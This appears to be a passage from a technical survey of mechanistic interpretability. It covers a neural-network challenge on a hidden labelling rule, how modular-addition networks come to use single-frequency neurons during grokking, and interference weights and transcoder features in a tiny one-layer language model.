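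They tested the AND with causal scrubbing, swapping in values from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implied the swap shouldn't matter. With every permitted swap made, the original network's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 94.1%, and the fixed-attention network's fell from about 93% to 88.8%. They attributed one or two points of the drop to leaving out a third direction, and two or three to treating each filter as simply on or off. The test covers only the step from the residual stream to the label, so it gives no evidence about how the lists arise or whether the changing attention matters.

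### Four neurons

A few months later, Rick Goldstein proposed a different interpretation in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*. He multiplied each neuron's activation by its effect on the difference between the two logits to measure how strongly the neuron pushes the output toward 1 or 0 on each pair. When he kept four chosen neurons and set everything else that feeds the output to zero, the sign of their total contribution matched the network's label on 98.7% of pairs.

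| Neuron | Vote | Where it is active | Weights over y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 877 | 0 | Right part of some rows | Roughly rising |
| 397 | 0 | Left part of some rows | Roughly falling |
| 632 | 1 | Right part of some rows | Roughly rising |
| 78 | 1 | Whole rows | Irregular and small |

A row here means all the pairs with the same x. Most of the other strong neurons fell into the same four groups, with a small fifth group that pushed the output toward 1 on the left. There are about 46 billion ways to choose four neurons from 1,024, so the 98.7% would be more convincing if other members of each group worked as well. The 98.7% is also not comparable with the 91.5% for the two filters, because the four neurons receive their real inputs, including the changing attention, while the filters start from the tokens alone.

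Goldstein also used the term "extended embedding", but he included W_in, so his version is the list of token-to-neuron weights at average attention. For example, a neuron might switch on once y passes a cutoff that depends on x. Its pre-activation is T₁[x] + T₂[y] plus a constant, and it has to be about zero at the cutoff. If T₂[y] is y and the constant is zero, then T₁[34] has to be −33.5 and T₁[40] has to be −64.5, so the weight of x encodes where its row changes. The number 37 is always labelled 0, so its weight has to be quite different.

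The weights of neuron 877 over x look chaotic in numerical order. Goldstein highlighted only the numbers whose rows should change from 1 to 0 at the line X+Y=133. Their weights were among the highest and roughly rose with x. They should rise because the cutoff in y falls by one each time x rises by one, and the weights over y also rise. The weight of x plus the weight of 133 − x in the second position should therefore be constant, and this sum was flatter than the weights of x alone. Neuron 632 is used for the boundary x² = 200√y, where the cutoff rises with x, and its weights over x roughly fell.

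Some of the irregularity comes from the order in which we plot the numbers. Grouping them by row type reveals a trend, much as sorting by logarithm does for multiplication. But Goldstein took the groups from the published rule, the trends are rough, and he judged most of them by eye. When he tried 134 in place of 133, the sum looked even flatter, which made him wonder whether he was overfitting.

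He found more definite evidence about attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected to learn nothing interesting from it, and thought that the changing patterns only added noise that the network had learned to correct. Goldstein fixed the heads selectively:

| Heads left free to vary | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| 4 | 95.4% |
| 2 | 97.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 98.9% |

Freeing any other single head raised agreement to at most 93.3%. Two heads therefore account for about 85% of the disagreement caused by fixing attention. Goldstein thinks these heads carry information about y, and head 2 is the only one whose positional scores favour the second number. In support of this, a linear classifier always identified x from the stream after attention, but identified y only 78% of the time. An imprecise y would make the network misplace the cutoffs.

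### The hand-built model

Before writing up this reading, Goldstein tested whether it could work. In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (2023), he set the weights of a one-layer transformer by hand. One head copies x, another copies y, and each of 24 neurons compares y with a cutoff stored in the embedding of x. Two more neurons handle the rows that never change. The model reproduces Casper's rule on all 12,769 pairs, although Goldstein had to add a distinction that his original hypothesis lacked.

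This proves that the architecture can implement the rule with cutoffs, but not that training finds this solution. Goldstein compared the two models using a linear classifier on the stream after attention. It predicted the trained network's labels 85.2% of the time, but the hand-built model's only 75.5%. He then changed how the hand-built model combines x and y, which raised its figure to 84.0%, but many different designs could be adjusted to match one number. He became slightly less confident in the hypothesis, and later wrote that he couldn't be certain his explanation was even partially correct.

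### Does failing to find the rule count against the method?

Nobody recovered Casper's rule from the weights. He declared the challenge "solved" with an asterisk, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had made a strong case that recovering the rule was infeasible. He praised their work but saw the outcome as a warning. He argued that if networks interpolate between examples instead of learning programs, researchers shouldn't expect to find neat algorithms like the one for modular addition, and even a very good understanding of a network may not teach us much about its subject.

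Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't regard this as a loss, because they wanted to find out what the network does and had mostly done so. They also doubted that knowing the rule would improve predictions of the network's behaviour.

The last claim is hard to defend for ordinary inputs, since the rule predicts the network's label 98.6% of the time and their two filters only 91.5%. But the rule doesn't predict what would happen if we changed the attention or the residual stream, and a mechanistic account should do better at that.

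Their main point seems right. Each x occurs in about 56 training pairs, enough for the network to learn the pattern of its row without using x^1.5. A table with one entry per number fits the data as well as the formula does, so training wouldn't favor the formula. An analyst who read "x^1.5 modulo 8" from these weights would probably have been describing a formula the network hadn't learned.

This also suggests why the network learned the irregular bars so well but made its mistakes near the curved boundaries, a question Casper left open. Dozens of examples make a row's type clear, but only those nearest the cutoff determine exactly where it is. With half the pairs held out, an average of two untrained pairs lie between the closest training pairs on either side of a cutoff.

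This one case isn't enough to support Casper's broader pessimism, because he chose a rule that a network had little chance of learning as a formula. Later puzzles have tended to set a different problem. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series still running in 2026, solvers know the task and try to find the algorithm that the network learned.

### What would settle the rest

The two accounts are more similar than they appear. An AND of two filters gives 0 whenever either filter fails. Neurons 397 and 877 push the output toward 0 on the left and right of a row, and neuron 78 pushes it toward 1 across whole rows. If neurons 397 and 877 each fire when a different filter fails, and neuron 78 supplies the default of 1, these three neurons compute the AND. We could check this by comparing the input weights of neurons 397 and 877 with the directions α and β. Neither account reports this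 comparison.

Goldstein also came to think that the network could both interpolate and follow a coherent algorithm. It might combine a few row patterns systematically while estimating the cutoffs from nearby examples. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far.

The accounts still differ on whether two filters are enough. If the weights over y rise or fall steadily in both filters, each filter passes a single run of y values that starts at one end of the row. The overlap of two such runs is also a single run, so the filters can't produce a row that goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. Casper's rule has nine of these rows, including 38 and 39. Four voting neurons could produce them, since neuron 632 can outvote the others on the right. Comparing both accounts with the network's labels on those nine rows would be more informative than another average over all pairs.

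They also disagree about attention. We could replace the patterns of heads 2 and 4 with their patterns from a pair that has the same y but a different x, and then with their patterns from a pair that has the same x but a different y. If these heads mainly carry y, the first swap should hurt performance much less. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn predicted that a network trained with fixed attention would do almost as well, and training one would test this.

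We could test whether the network learned any part of the formula by retraining it without the pairs in which x is 38, while keeping 38 as a second number. The network would still learn roughly where 38 belongs among the other numbers, since both positions use the same token embedding. A network that had learned the formula could then predict the pattern of row 38, but one that stores a separate pattern for each number could not do so reliably.

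## Why does training give neurons a single frequency?

Addition modulo 113 has a symmetry. If we add 5 to the first number and 5 to the answer, every correct sum becomes another correct sum. This shift leaves the full table of sums unchanged, so training on that table doesn't depend on which number we call 0.

Adding s to every number turns cos(wa+φ) into cos(wa+φ+ws), which changes the wave's phase but not its frequency or amplitude. In complex form, the shift multiplies e^(iwa) by the constant e^(iws). Up to a constant factor, the 113 complex waves are the only functions of the number that a one-step shift merely rescales.

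Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves directly from the training data. For each first number x, they tabulate how often each second number occurs with each answer. Since the answer is always the second number shifted by x, each table is a shift matrix, and the Fourier waves are eigenvectors of all these matrices. The same method works for XOR, which compares binary digits, on the numbers 0 to 63. There the shared eigenvectors are patterns of 1 and −1 called the Hadamard basis, and the neurons of a trained network moved towards these patterns.

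The symmetry makes waves natural, but it doesn't explain why each neuron has only one frequency. A shift by one turns a neuron that responds only to 57 into one that responds only to 58, so a network with one such neuron per number is as symmetric as a network of waves. A neuron that mixes two frequencies also keeps the same two after a shift. The rest of the explanation has to come from how the network computes its answer and how training changes the weights.

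### What happened in the 2023 addition model

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer that quickly fit its training sums but got most other sums wrong until around epoch 10,000, when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking. To see what happened before it, they took the key frequencies of the finished model and measured two losses throughout training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the constant and the waves in a + b at those frequencies in the logits. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and measured performance on the training sums.

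| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

During memorisation, the model fits the training sums without the key frequencies. The excluded loss then rises because the model increasingly depends on those frequencies, even for sums it had already memorised. By the time test loss drops, the circuit is largely in place, and training only has to remove the memorised solution that interferes with it.

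Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, seems to drive both later phases. The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation, then sharply during cleanup. The Gini coefficients of the embedding and the neuron-logit map rise sharply during cleanup, so fewer frequencies carry most of the weight. With less weight decay, the jump came much later, and without weight decay or some other regularisation, it didn't come at all. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, so there was no delay.

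These measures describe the whole network, so they show that a few frequencies come to dominate but not how an individual neuron ends up with one of them.

### Solutions written by hand

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives periodic weights that solve modular addition in a two-layer network with squaring neurons. Each neuron receives cos(wa+φ_a) + cos(wb+φ_b), squares it, and adds the result to the logit for c with weight cos(wc+φ_a+φ_b). *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) multiplies this out and shows that the phases cancel in only one term, a multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)). If the phases are random, the other terms average out as the network gets wider. Summing the remaining term over all frequencies from 1 to (p−1)/2 gives (p−1)/2 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong one.

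The doubled phase in the addition circuit is the case φ_a = φ_b. Separate phases have the advantage of also cancelling the false peaks at 2a and 2b.

The averaging takes a fair number of neurons. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) built such networks for sums modulo 97. Accuracy was 99.97% with 128 squaring neurons, but only 75% with 128 ReLU neurons. Increasing the number of ReLU neurons to 512 raised accuracy to 99.99%.

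Gromov also presented evidence that training produces this solution, and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* reports similar weights in networks trained to add four numbers modulo 11. But the fact that the solution works doesn't explain why training reaches it, since a large enough lookup table would work too.

### Why one frequency is the best use of a neuron

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked which network of a given weight size has the largest margin, where the margin is the smallest lead of a correct logit over a wrong one. Liu and Lu (2026) restate the answer for modular addition in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*. If a two-layer network has at least 4(p−1) squaring neurons, every neuron in a maximum-margin solution has a single frequency and an output phase equal to the sum of its two input phases, and every frequency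 has at least one neuron. For p = 113, this means at least 448 neurons.

A simpler calculation shows where the preference for one frequency comes from. Suppose a squaring neuron has amplitudes α_k and β_k at frequency k in its weights for the two numbers, and γ_k in its output weights. Summed over all pairs, its contribution to the correct logit's lead over the average logit is proportional to

Σ_k α_k β_k γ_k cos(φ_a + φ_b − φ_c)

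where the three phases are those at frequency k. The cosine is largest when the output phase φ_c equals φ_a + φ_b. Now fix the sum of the squared weights and divide it evenly among n frequencies. Each amplitude falls by a factor of √n, each product of three by n√n, and the total over n frequencies by √n. A neuron split between two frequencies therefore contributes only 71% as much as a neuron with one. If the contribution were a product of two amplitudes instead of three, splitting would cost nothing.

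The margin argument has two limits. It measures weight size by summing the cubes of the neurons' lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay uses squares. It also describes the best network without showing that training reaches it. The first limit matters less early in training because, as He and colleagues point out, lowering the usual loss while the weights are small is nearly the same as raising the average lead described above.

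### How one frequency outgrows the rest

In their February 2026 study, He and colleagues analysed how the weights of a two-layer network change during training. The network has squaring neurons and one-hot inputs, and it uses the same input weights for both numbers. They trained it on the full table by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. If all weights start small, the network gives every answer almost the same probability, so the neurons hardly affect one another. The frequencies within a neuron don't affect one another either.

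Let α and γ be a neuron's input and output amplitudes at one frequency, and let D = 2φ − ψ be the gap between its doubled input phase φ and its output phase ψ. Then

dα/dt ≈ 2pαγ cos D

dγ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4γ + α²/γ) sin D

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus.)

The last equation drives D towards zero, where the doubled-phase rule holds. α²γ sin D stays constant, so growth and alignment are linked. When α²γ has grown eightfold, a D that started at 90° has fallen to about 7°.

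Under the first two equations, a small lead grows. Once the phases are aligned, α approaches √2γ, and γ grows at a rate proportional to γ². Suppose one frequency starts with an amplitude of 1.1 and another with 1.0. When the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown only tenfold, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.1 to 11. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at 1.1. A frequency can also come to dominate by starting closer to alignment, since cos D multiplies its growth.

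The formal results cover special starting points. One theorem shows that a neuron that starts with a single frequency keeps it through the early stage. Another shows that when all frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest phase gap comes to dominate with high probability. A follow-up, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (June, He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), removes most of this restriction. It shows that from a continuous random start, each neuron converges to a single frequency with probability one, and each frequency is equally likely. The proof shows that mixed states are either unstable balance points or so rare that a random start avoids them. It still assumes squaring neurons, small logits and the full table, and normalises each neuron's weight vectors to unit length.

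In the modulo-23 ReLU network from the February study, every neuron ended up with one main frequency. He and colleagues used ReLU partly because neurons that square their input train badly in practice. When they tracked every frequency in one neuron from a small random start, the one that came to dominate had begun with a fairly large amplitude and a small phase gap. The runaway growth that favors one frequency within a neuron also favors some neurons over others, so a few well-aligned neurons dominate the output before the rest have grown.

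### Waves that aren't quite sines

ReLU neurons don't keep exactly one frequency. He and colleagues started a neuron at frequency 1 and after 30,000 steps found small amounts of frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights, and 2 and 3 in its output weights. They prove that the push towards the r-th multiple of the main frequency falls off as 1/r². According to their theorem, only odd multiples reach the output weights, but both their experiment and a direct calculation show the odd-only pattern in the input weights instead.

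Swaroop found a much larger departure in ReLU networks with 256 neurons and separate weights for the two numbers, trained on 30% of the sums modulo 97. The input weights were almost square waves, with intermediate values only near sign changes. A perfect square wave has only 81% of its power at its main frequency, so "single frequency" here means one repeating shape. In 96% of neurons, the three weight vectors had the same main frequency. In all the clearly periodic neurons, the output phase was almost exactly the sum of the input phases.

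The ReLU may cause the square shape. If a ReLU neuron starts with aligned cosine weights, the gradient on its input weights is zero at the crest of the wave and largest an eighth of a cycle away, so training raises the shoulders and flattens the top. Swaroop's hand-built networks also did better with square input waves when they used ReLU neurons, and with cosines when they used squaring neurons. This doesn't explain why He and colleagues got nearly perfect cosines from ReLU neurons. The two studies differ in modulus, amount of training data and whether the numbers share weights, any of which could matter.

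### Periodic structure before generalisation

Swaroop also tested how early the structure appears. For each neuron, he kept only the main frequency and the three phases, then rebuilt the input weights as square waves and the output weights as cosines. When 30% of the training labels were randomised, the original networks got 0.4% of the held-out sums right, while the rebuilt versions got 95.8%. Rebuilding also gave substantial accuracy when a network had just memorised its training sums and still failed on the rest. The same procedure didn't produce this result with random weights.

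The rebuilt network has equal amplitudes and no other frequencies, so the procedure does by hand much of what cleanup does during training. The procedure shows that the weights already contain the right frequencies and phases, although the original network can't yet use them well.

This fits the other accounts. In Nanda et al.'s 2023 transformer, the circuit formed before test loss dropped. He et al. trained a network on 75% of the sums modulo 23 and saw a noisy single-frequency pattern by the end of memorisation, at step 2,200. The two studies differ on when the weight norm fell. In Nanda et al.'s transformer, it fell throughout circuit formation and cleanup. In He et al.'s network, it was still rising when test loss fell sharply, and it began to fall only around step 10,000. A falling weight norm is therefore not a reliable sign that a periodic circuit is forming.

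Wang and colleagues give weight decay a more specific role. Their equations for each frequency resemble those of He and colleagues, with a decay term added. If a neuron's three amplitudes are aligned and all equal to x, they reduce to

dx/dt = Cx² − λx

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a constant. The amplitude grows if it starts above λ/C and shrinks to zero if it starts below. Weight decay thus acts as a threshold that removes weak frequencies, and whole neurons if none of their frequencies is strong enough.

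They tested this on networks with 2,000 GELU neurons, using 80% of the sums modulo 113 and randomising 10% of the training labels.

| Weight decay λ | Training sums | Randomised labels | Test sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | About 0% right |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorised | Nearly all right |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Ignored | Generalises well |
| 0.001 | Not learned | Not learned | Not learned |

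Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had one dominant frequency. Their growth came almost entirely from the correctly labelled sums. In a separate test modulo 7, only about half of the 50 neurons settled on a single frequency. The simplified equations predicted the final frequency of 93% of those neurons, which is well above chance with three possible frequencies.

In both 2026 accounts, the activation function also needs an even part. Knowing *a* alone leaves every answer equally likely, so the part of a neuron's response that is linear in its input provides no training signal. The next term in the expansion, the square, multiplies a function of *a* by a function of *b*. Wang and colleagues found that linear and tanh neurons, which lack this term, generalised poorly, while squaring and ReLU neurons did well. This matches the earlier test in which He and colleagues swapped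 activation functions after training.

### A neuron that never settles

Training doesn't give every neuron a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) describes one ReLU neuron trained on the full addition table without weight decay. The neuron is initially active only on the pair 0 + 0, and its output weights lower the logit of the right answer. Training reduces its activation to zero, where the gradient vanishes and the weights freeze. The frozen weights have a spike at one number, so their power is spread equally across all frequencies, with 1/56 in each for p = 113.

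This happens for a whole region of starting weights, so it has positive probability under random initialisation. In an appendix that Memana developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, the neuron instead stays active and memorises one pair forever, and all frequencies are again equal.

The result doesn't contradict the June theorem, which concerns squaring neurons, but it rules out a general theorem for ReLU. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. With independent standard Gaussian weights for 113 numbers, the chance that a neuron starts active on exactly one pair is below 10⁻⁶³. Neurons could still reach a similar state later in training, and real networks contain some irregular neurons. Removing these from Swaroop's networks changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points on average.

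### The gap between these networks and a transformer

In nearly all of this theory, the inputs are one-hot and each neuron has its own free weight for every number. In the addition model, the corresponding weights are the product W_in W_O W_V W_E, scaled by attention. All 512 neurons share the embedding and the OV matrices, so if training strengthens a frequency in W_E, that frequency becomes stronger for every neuron that responds to it. The neurons therefore don't evolve independently, even when the weights are small.

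This may be why the transformer uses five frequencies when the theory predicts all 56. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studied a somewhat closer case, in which each number was represented by a shifted copy of a template made of three waves of unequal strength. A two-layer network with squaring activations learned the frequencies in separate steps. A transformer's embedding could create similar inequalities between frequencies, but it also changes during training, which their setting leaves out.

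The proofs also leave out attention, although it supplies some of the products of a and b in the addition model. That model was trained on 30% of the table with AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately. Shifting the numbers only reorders the columns of W_E, so AdamW preserves the symmetry of the full table, but it can mix frequencies that plain gradient flow would keep separate. The symmetry argument therefore applies to the transformer better than the equations for competition do.

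### Straight lines

None of these works explains the linear features in Anders's subtraction model. The numbers 0 to 99 have two ends, so a shift is no longer an exact symmetry. But shifting a straight line only adds a constant, which a neuron's bias can offset. Lines are therefore natural away from the ends in much the same way as waves are on a circle.

Wang and colleagues' equations suggest how training could produce the straight lines in Anders's sign neurons. In subtraction, either number alone gives some information about the sign of the answer. If a and b are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, the probability of "+" is (a + 1)/100 given a, which rises in a straight line, and (100 − b)/100 given b, which falls in one. The first-order term in the equations, which vanishes for modular addition, changes a neuron's weight for each number in proportion to these probabilities.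 It would therefore add a rising line over one number and a falling line over the other.

That is an inference from equations for a two-layer network, not an established result. Training a subtraction model with a smooth activation such as GELU, starting from small weights, could test it. First-order terms dominate while the weights are small, so the lines should appear before the waves.

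## Can the same pathways be read in a one-layer language model?

The path expansion applies to text as it does to arithmetic. In a one-layer language model without normalisation, the same matrix products give every neuron's exact weights for each token and position, but these weights are harder to interpret than those in the arithmetic model.

Fitting a curve to a neuron's weights requires putting the tokens in order. When the tokens are numbers, a Fourier transform of the weights is informative only because the numbers can be put in numerical order or in another order given by logarithms. A language model's vocabulary consists of word fragments, punctuation marks and individual bytes, and nobody knows an order for these that would make a neuron's weights form a line or a wave. Researchers usually sort the tokens by weight instead and read the top of the list, which ignores thousands of middling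 weights and assumes that the largest ones matter most.

Neurons in language models also tend to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responded to both French legal text and closing brackets in code, the top of its list would mix the two. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap is tolerable because any one passage uses only a few of the features.

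### How overlap creates weights that serve no purpose

Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream carries five words, and each of the MLP's five units should respond to a different word. The ideal table of word-to-unit weights has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. That table has rank 5, but a product of matrices that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2, so many of the zeros must become nonzero.

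One good compromise is to space the five words 72° apart around a circle and point each unit's input weights at its own word. The weight between a word and a unit is then the cosine of the angle between them. With a bias of −0.31, the first unit behaves as follows.

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight into unit 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Pre-activation | 0.69 | 0 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0 |
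| Activation | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit works perfectly when words arrive one at a time, but anyone reading its weights would conclude that word 3 inhibits it almost as strongly as word 1 excites it. If word 1 is French and word 3 is a Python keyword, and the two never occur in the same text, the weight of −0.81 never affects the output because it only pushes an inactive unit further below its threshold.

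If the two words did occur together, and attention copied both into the stream at full strength, the unit would receive 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. That is below its threshold of 0.31, so it would fail to detect its word. The weight can therefore have no effect or cause an error, depending on the text.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights. In their simplest model, 100 features pass through 20 dimensions and should come out unchanged. They trained it twice from different random starts. The weights the task needs were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. Retraining is therefore one way to recognise interference, provided both models learn the same features.

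A harder version compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions and must reproduce a random circuit instead of copying its input. In that version, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights could not separate them. Olah and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them.

### Replacing the neurons with sparser units

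To get units that each respond to one thing, researchers often replace the MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input:

f = ReLU(W_enc r + b_enc)

MLP output ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

The entries of f are the transcoder's features. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total activation, so only a few features are active at a time. A row of W_enc maps the MLP input to a feature's pre-activation, just as a row of W_in does for a neuron, so the whole path expansion also applies to features.

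*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used this to read features in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Its "de-embedding" of a feature is the feature's row of W_enc W_E, which corresponds to the direct token-to-neuron weights. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest weights include "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

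They also tried to work out what features in the ninth layer do without seeing any text that activates them. They traced one feature back to first-layer features whose top tokens were semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, and guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations. The hidden examples, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed the guess. Besides the weights, they used the features' activations on particular prompts, with the words hidden. They treated attention patterns as fixed, so they didn't explain why the model attends where it does.

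A transcoder is still a substitute for the MLP, and Olah (2025) warns in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that it may produce the right output by a different mechanism, much as two sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy logic model, where transcoders that span several layers replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. A model with a single MLP has no chain of layers to shorten, but its transcoder could still use a different mechanism from the MLP. The weights into a transcoder feature therefore describe exactly what drives that feature, but are only indirect evidence of what drives the original neurons.

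### A language model written out as 331 million weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer language model on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, and expanded the complete model in this way. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 entries, four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons. It has no normalisation layers or biases, and its positional embedding uses fixed sines and cosines.

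They replaced the 1,024 neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then multiplied the weights along every path between tokens, positions, features and logits. They call the entries of these products virtual weights, because the model never stores them. The 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions make 5,120 possible input sources.

| Family | Matrix product | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to features, direct | W_enc [W_E, W_pos] | 21.0 million |
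| Inputs to features, through four heads | W_enc W_O W_V [W_E, W_pos] | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to logits, direct | W_U [W_E, W_pos] | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to logits, through four heads | W_U W_O W_V [W_E, W_pos] | 83.9 million |
| Features to logits | W_U W_dec | 16.8 million |
| Attention scores between pairs of inputs | (W_Q [W_E, W_pos])ᵀ W_K [W_E, W_pos] | 104.9 million |

The total is 331,350,016, over a hundred times the number of parameters. The first two families in the table correspond to the token-to-neuron and position-to-neuron weights. They give each feature five lists of 5,120 numbers, whereas a neuron in the modular addition model has four lists of 113 that matter.

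The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP perfectly, so Turner and colleagues add its error back to the logits as a correction for each token of text. This keeps the expanded model's output exact, but the virtual weights don't explain the part of the MLP's output that the correction supplies.

### Effective weights and helpful weights

With so many weights, the first task is to find out which ones matter. Turner and colleagues measure this in two ways.

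A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. Suppose the weight contributes a vector a to the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only the variation within a counts:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here p is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and E is an average over text. If a weight w affects only one logit j, this becomes ½w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)], where s is the strength of the source. On the direct path, s is 1 when the source token is present. A large weight onto an implausible token therefore has little effect. When s = 1, a weight of 3 onto a token with probability 0.0001 scores 0.00045, while a weight of 1 onto a token with probability 0.2 scores 0.08, nearly 180 times as much.

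Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. For a weight into logit j, removal changes the loss by

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw)))

and by an additional sw if j is the correct next token. When w is positive, the logarithm is negative, so a positive weight can help only if its target is sometimes the right answer.

The large weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. That continuation never occurs in the training data, so any effect the weight has makes the predictions worse. If we sort the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible upper-case continuations.

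Turner and colleagues use the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" to show how the model can predict the right token even when each path alone favors a wrong one. After "IN", the direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three paths score fairly highly. A mistaken weight on one path does little harm as long as the other paths lower the same token's score.

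A feature's largest weights onto the logits are sometimes helpful. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are for Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and all of them help. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are for Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those weights down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

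Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from all six families and measured their helpfulness over a billion tokens. Some moderately effective weights were helpful and others harmful, but the most effective ones were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The weights that drive features generally had less effect on the output than those that go straight to the logits, but they followed the same pattern.

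### What switches the newline feature on?

Transcoder feature 1254 fires strongly on newlines and weakly on some other whitespace tokens. It fires most strongly in blocks of repeated declarations in languages such as Java and C#. We might expect newline to have the largest weight in its direct token table.

The feature's largest positive direct weights instead come from positions. Newline is one of many tokens with weak positive weights. The whitespace tokens, on which the feature sometimes fires, have the strongest negative weights. An analyst who read only this table would probably conclude that the feature responds to certain positions in the sequence.

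Positions turn out to have little effect on the feature. Position vectors also reach it through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. Across all positions in 271 passages of text, a line fitted to one against the other has a slope of −0.993 and an r² of 0.912. These figures imply that the sum still varies about 30% as much as either input does, but even at its largest, the sum is only about 30% of what it takes to switch the feature on.

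Turner and colleagues don't explain why the two inputs cancel. The heads may attend mostly to nearby tokens. The position vectors they copy would then be similar to the current token's, at least in the slow waves, and an OV matrix could reverse their effect.

The remaining input comes from the tokens that attention copies. In code, newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to earlier tokens such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them. This input indicates that the text contains declarations but doesn't distinguish a newline from a space.

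The direct token weight makes that distinction by changing how much attention input the feature needs. If θ is its threshold, including its bias, and d is the direct weight of the current token, the feature fires when

attention input from tokens > θ − d − position inputs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that θ is 1 and the position inputs cancel completely. A newline with d = 0.1 needs an attention input of 0.9 to reach θ, while a space with d = −1 needs 2. An attention input of 1.5 would switch the feature on at the newline and leave it off at the space. The feature can therefore be selective for newlines even though newline's own weight is small, because the competing tokens have much lower weights.

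The current token sets the feature's threshold, so the threshold changes from one token of the text to the next, unlike in the addition model, where the current token is always "=".

Ranking the inputs by effectiveness or helpfulness highlights the newline and the negative whitespace weights, which were hidden or puzzling when ranked by size alone. The ranking captures inhibition because Turner and colleagues remove each weight and recompute the feature's activation.

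### Most of the weights can go, but too many remain

If most of the 331 million virtual weights are interference, deleting them should leave a much smaller model to read. Turner and colleagues deleted weights in order of increasing effectiveness and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
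| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), compared with 8.32 for guessing evenly among all 4,096 tokens. Removing 70% of the weights loses about 0.2% of this improvement over guessing, and removing 85% loses about 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights first does much worse. Keeping only 1% of the weights would leave about as many as the original model has parameters, but performance at that level is poor.

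A better ranking might make it possible to remove more weights. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns a ranking instead of computing one from a formula. On a toy model of interference with 128 × 128 virtual weights, the weights it kept achieved a lower loss than the intact model, because it removed harmful weights as well as useless ones.

Turner and colleagues doubt that any ranking would do much better on their language model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Counting only the weights whose helpfulness is statistically distinguishable from zero still leaves tens of percent, which is tens of millions of weights for a single layer.

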